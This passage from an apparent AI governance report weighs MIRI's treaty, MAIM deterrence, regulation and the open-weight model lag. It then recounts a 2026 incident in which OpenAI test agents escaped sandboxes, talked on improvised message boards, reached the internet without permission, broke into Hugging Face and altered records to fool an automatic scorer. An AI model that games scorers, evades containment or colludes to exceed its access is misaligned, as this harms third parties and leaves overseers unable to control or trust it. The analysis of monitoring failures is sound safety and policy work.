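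The argument applies to outside developers only if ungated AI becomes capable of devastation on Bostrom's scale. Enough independent actors must be able to obtain it that at least one will misuse it or lose control of it. This condition is easier to meet than in the case of easy nukes, because even a well-meaning developer can lose control. Defences must also be unable to stop the attack or contain the damage. If verified software, vaccines and other protections limited the damage to a local disaster, the world could tolerate a few outside developers.

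The second condition does not yet hold for frontier training, because only a few companies and states can afford it, and governments could supervise them without watching everybody. The condition becomes more plausible as training gets cheaper and weights spread. The third condition is the hardest to judge because it concerns attacks and defences that nobody has invented yet. MIRI's drafters think it almost certain that at least one new technology will be too dangerous and too hard to defend against. They name biological weapons as a possible example, and biology is also where the case for hardened infrastructure was weakest.

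*On the vulnerable world hypothesis* points out that Bostrom explicitly leaves open whether the world is vulnerable. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making mass destruction easier for small groups, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Even if the hypothesis is true, it shows only that preventing devastation would take much stronger policing and governance. Whether people should accept those powers also depends on how they might be used.

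### The danger of the remedy

A body that can find every dangerous AI project can probably also track down every political opponent. MIRI's treaty would put the world's AI chips in a limited number of facilities, keep records of where AI researchers work and might let the council switch chips off remotely. An official could use these powers to close a rival's company or question a dissident about research he had never done.

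Tyrannies have usually needed many people to cooperate, and some of those people could refuse. AI may weaken this check by doing the work of informers, censors and soldiers. A government that exempted its own AI from the ban could keep using it this way while denying it to everyone else, and there might be no free country left to oppose it.

The drafters admit that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but argue that the present course is worse because one to ten people could end up controlling the first superintelligence. They would limit the risk of abuse by defining the inspectors' powers narrowly, sharing control among several countries and requiring openness.

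The comparison is fair if the alternative is an unrestrained race. It is less persuasive against a plan that combines better defences with limited regulation, since that plan would also avoid giving one group complete control. The treaty's checks protect some countries far more than others. The United States and China can veto each other, but together they can amend the treaty without any other member's consent. A member that objected could leave, but only after the council had taken steps to keep it from building superintelligence.

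The duration of an authority's powers matters as much as their strength. Suppose outsiders create a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year. An authority reduces this to 0.1 per cent, but has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny. Over 15 years, the combined risk is about 9 per cent with the authority and 14 per cent without it. If good defences then arrive but the authority stays for another 50 years, it adds a 22 per cent risk of tyranny for very little benefit. Anyone who considers permanent tyranny as bad as the catastrophe would want the authority to end when the defences arrive.

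The treaty has no fixed end date. MIRI suggests lifting the restrictions when alignment research has years of success behind it and governments can control misuse. A conference would review the treaty every three years, but the council would decide whether these conditions had been met, and either of its two members could block a change. If the treaty expired unless both governments renewed it, its powers would be less likely to outlast the emergency, but either government could end the ban by doing nothing.

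### What governments can compel now

No government has powers on this scale over foreign developers. The European Union comes closest, with its powers over companies that want to sell in its market. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, and order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from sale. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

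The strictest of these rules cover models that pose a systemic risk, which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. That threshold is ten times MIRI's limit, and the act requires precautions for models above it, whereas the treaty would ban them. The act does not cover AI used exclusively for defence or national security, so the Commission could do little about a secret military project. It could also do little about a foreign laboratory that never offers its model in Europe.

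American state laws mostly require disclosure. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws may expose a careless company, but they do not cap the scale of training or apply to a foreign laboratory that does no business in either state.

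Six technology companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that covers internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The United States still relies mainly on chip export controls to influence developers abroad.

The United States and China have begun to talk, and Washington has announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel resembles an early step in MIRI's staged route to a treaty, in which officials first set up secure communications and warn each other of major training runs. The later steps, such as joint tests of inspection methods and binding limits on training, are much harder. Under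 MAIM, a government could also use an incident channel to explain that a suspicious project was harmless before anyone attacked it.

MIRI's treaty would work only if the United States, China and the places that make advanced chips joined, and if the United States and China could bring in or suppress every other serious developer. The technical body would monitor declared chips and research, while national intelligence agencies looked for anything hidden. Members could compel companies at home by law and other countries by sanctions or force. This makes the leading states a central authority as defined here, except in their dealings with each other. A single outsider that built superintelligence could cause the extinction the treaty is meant to prevent, because the treaty provides no defence against superintelligence once it exists.

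MAIM requires no signed agreement, but at least two rival powers must be able to find and disable each other's projects and understand each other's threats. Each monitors the others with its own spies and satellites. Each can compel a rival only to the extent that its threat of attack is believable, and must rely on the host government to deal with a private group. A developer outside the arrangement that stayed hidden until its AI was ready could take control of the world or lose control of the AI, and by then it might be too late for sabotage.

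## Two tests in practice: open-weight models and the Hugging Face break-in

MIRI's treaty and MAIM both treat an outsider as a company or state whose project somebody could find and stop. Two outsiders that appeared in 2026 do not fit this description well. Chinese companies published powerful models that anyone can download, so there is no single project to stop. And in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated.

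### How far behind the open models are

Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its researchers combine results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open model available and looked for the last date when no closed model had been significantly better.

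The lag depends partly on what counts as catching up. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in April, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from the previous November, scored 153.5, but the scores are uncertain enough that the difference could be chance. If an open model has to score strictly higher to count as caught up, the average lag rises to six months.

Even that estimate of the lag may be too short. Epoch AI points out that open models tend to do worse on tests with secret questions, and that laboratories do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that factor applied to Epoch AI's average, the lag would be nearly eight months.

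Performance on cyberattacks matters more for safety than average performance across many subjects. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, reports tests of two Chinese models. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind. The institute also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier, and V4-Pro did worse. In 2025 the institute had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

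The institute has less confidence in the network result because it has only a few such networks, and they contain no active defenders. It also warned that it could not predict from its figures whether open models would match two closed models from April 2026, which represented some of the largest advances in cyber ability it had seen.

Later tests suggest that open developers have not yet matched them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cyber index in October 2026, six to seven months behind. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government testers found that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the American leaders. CAISI, the American testing body, had also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed models.

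### Why a release is permanent

A company that sells access to a closed model can watch for misuse, improve the safeguards, ban customers or withdraw the model. It loses all these options if it publishes the weights. As AISI explains, people can then remove the safeguards, pass on copies and run them on private computers that nobody monitors. A government could order the developer to take down the original file, but it would not know everyone who already had a copy.

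Using a copy can also be cheap. The institute estimated that a long attack on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, but about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison.

This is a serious problem for a plan that needs years of restraint. The 2024 bargain assumed a wait of about ten years. Suppose its members had a model too dangerous to use without the gatekeeper. If open developers stayed seven months behind, anyone could download a comparable model with more than nine years of the wait left. A one-year lag would still leave about nine years.

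Publication also makes the threat of discovery a weaker deterrent. Once a rival has published its model's weights, the others can punish the rival but cannot remove the danger. To prevent it, they must act before the release, when they have less evidence that the model is dangerous.

The lag does give defenders some time to use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before open models can exploit them. But seven months is less than half the 15 months ARIA has allowed for its cybersecurity projects.

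These measurements were all made while developers were free to compete, and a ban would change their behaviour. Open developers need chips, which the countries behind a ban could withhold. They may also learn from closed models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, and they would lose this help if the leading laboratories stopped releasing new models. A company with the world's strongest ungated model might prefer to keep the weights to itself. But if the leaders stopped improving their models, even a slow follower would eventually pass them. The present lag measures how quickly outsiders follow leaders who are still advancing, so we cannot use it to estimate how long a ban would hold them back.

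A compute limit would catch today's open models only if it were quite low. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model scored 148.2, close to the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 took about 11 times as much computation, though it labels that figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 would have exceeded MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP but not a limit of 10²⁵. Dalrymple's rule, which counts the computation behind a model's training data toward the model's own total, might put a distilled model over the higher limit if inspectors could prove where the data came from.

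Any ban would also take a useful tool away from defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous models, replies that criminals can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both may be right, since Hugging Face has engineers who could use an open model during an attack, and most hospitals do not.

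### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran them as agents in sandboxes, isolated computers that restrict what a program can reach. It switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers because they would have hidden the models' full abilities. Most of the harmful activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells to the public, also took part.

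The following dates come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Monitoring software raises an alert; staff trace it to a cyber evaluation and advise that the run need not stop |
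| 4–7 July | The agents' activity brings down an internal service; OpenAI repairs it and resumes the evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents create a new message board and regain access to the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads its staff to evidence linking the agents to the attack |
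| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the experimental model |

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They divided the work among themselves, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

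In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private collections of code. They went from controlling part of one system to administering several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes Hugging Face's own count of about 17,600 recovered actions.

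The damage was small for such a deep intrusion. According to Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents reached only five customer datasets, which were apparently connected with the tests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with its public models. An attacker with different aims might have altered models that thousands of other organisations download.

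The agents were trying to pass a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Some tasks were probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find answers online, whereas METR concludes that the agents were mostly looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. The agents had misunderstood how the scorer worked, so none of this effort raised their scores. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task but joined anyway, although a few refused.

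METR's account is the most independent one available, but its investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove confidential details. The investigators did not have access to the experimental model, and they relied on other, often unreliable AI systems to read most of the transcripts. They were not asked to judge OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

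### Finding the culprit

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, largely by using its own AI. It reported the attack to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, its staff found credentials that matched ones the attacker had taken.

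Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI had missed several earlier chances to stop the agents. Its failure to act on the alert of 27 June is the hardest to excuse, because staff understood that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and still let the evaluation continue. When the service failed a week later, the managers in charge of the response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered.

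OpenAI afterwards locked away the experimental model's weights and paused some training of models it intended to release. It now requires automated monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. Staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

Delangue said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged the company under American computer crime law, and compares the attack with the Morris worm, a student's experiment that spread across the early internet in 1988. He adds that the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company.

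His comparison shows a weakness in deterrence by sabotage. For nine days after the break-in began, even the developer did not know that its agents were responsible. If a government traced a similar attack to a foreign laboratory, it might reasonably think the attack was deliberate, and the laboratory would not be able to explain what had happened. The government could then start a conflict by retaliating for an accident.

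### Outsiders inside the coalition

OpenAI would be an obvious founding member of any coalition that adopted the gatekeeper, and it had tried to contain these agents. Yet for several days the agents acted on other people's computers without any check that their actions were safe. During that time they were ungated AI by this report's definition, regardless of any agreements OpenAI might have signed.

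Testing makes this problem hard to avoid, because a developer has to remove some of a model's safeguards to find out what it can do at its most dangerous. Dalrymple's 2023 rules would have required inspectors to test models for dangerous abilities during training, so the coalition's own safety procedures would regularly produce ungated AI. The tests are still necessary because without them nobody would know which models need the strictest containment.

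Other developers have had similar accidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions escapes reported by Anthropic and dozens of further incidents METR had documented across the major AI companies. Most were presumably much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, but even a small risk adds up over many tests. If a coalition carried out 200 large training runs and evaluations a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of a serious escape, the chance of at least one in a year would be about 87 per cent.

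The bargaining models in the 2024 plan do not cover this case, because they concern developers' choices and OpenAI did not choose to attack anyone. Better incentives might make a company spend more on containment, but a company with good intentions can still fail to build a secure sandbox.

### What each remedy would have changed

OpenAI had tested its sandbox but had no proof of the kind a gatekeeper requires. The agents found previously unknown flaws in a service the sandbox depended on, and a proof that covered the service could have ruled those flaws out.

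It might still have missed the first message board. According to OpenAI, agents built that one in May using only the access it had given them. The software had worked correctly, and the mistake was failing to specify that agents must not leave one another notes. The agents also learned to communicate this way during training, so a gatekeeper that examined models only before deployment would have acted too late.

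Simpler safeguards might have helped a great deal. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for customers can cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If that had reduced the 700 attackers to seven, the attack would probably have been far less effective, though a single agent was enough to start the message board. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. However, OpenAI reached both conclusions after the break-in, when it knew what to look for, and staff would still have had to act on the alert.

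Hardening Hugging Face with verified software might have removed the flaws that let the agents run commands on its servers. But the agents also used credentials that Hugging Face's users had left exposed on the internet, and verified software would still have accepted those. Hardening Hugging Face also would not have protected anyone else, such as the organisation whose application on a cloud service the agents had already taken over and used as a base.

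A compute limit would probably have changed very little. OpenAI describes the experimental model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a limit low enough to prevent the attack would probably have banned a product already on the market. The experimental model's distinguishing feature was its training in persistence and cooperation, which a count of operations would not reveal.

The inspectors in Dalrymple's 2023 rules could have made more difference than the limit itself. An inspector who saw the messages in late May would have had less reason than OpenAI's staff to keep the work on schedule. But the inspector might also have missed what the messages meant, as several people at OpenAI did.

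### More capable systems

The July agents wrote down their reasoning and left thousands of messages that investigators could read. Some altered the records of their own actions to deceive the automatic scorer, but METR found no case in which an agent's stated reason was to deceive people. Hugging Face could shut the agents out, and OpenAI could switch them off. A superintelligent system might hide its intentions, get past attempts to shut it out, or copy itself to computers that its developer did not control and could not switch off. The successful recovery is therefore weak evidence that people could recover from an escape by such a system.

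The escape is equally weak evidence that containing a superintelligent system is impossible. OpenAI had turned off useful safeguards, ignored warnings and relied on ordinary, unverified software. A developer that took containment much more seriously might do better, even with a stronger model.

The future lag between open and closed models is also hard to predict. If AI systems begin to do most AI research, the laboratory with the best system might pull so far ahead that open developers never catch up. But open developers might catch up quickly if the decisive advance is a simple idea that anyone could copy. Tests on 2026 models cannot show which outcome is more likely.

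The gatekeeper could contain open-weight models only if every developer able to train one near the frontier joined before publishing it. Anyone could see that a model had been released, but not monitor all the copies. Governments with the necessary laws could compel a developer before the release, but afterwards could compel only the users they found. One outsider who trained and released such a model could supply every other outsider, so the harm would depend on the most destructive person who used it and on how well everyone else could defend themselves.

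In the Hugging Face case, the developer whose participation was needed, OpenAI, would probably have already joined the coalition. OpenAI was responsible for monitoring its own agents, but Hugging Face noticed the attack first. OpenAI could shut the agents down once it knew what they were doing, while Hugging Face could only lock them out of its own systems. The agents had escaped by accident, and they did limited damage to Hugging Face and a few other companies. If a far more capable system escaped in the same way and spread beyond its developer's control, it could cause a global catastrophe even with every developer in the coalition.
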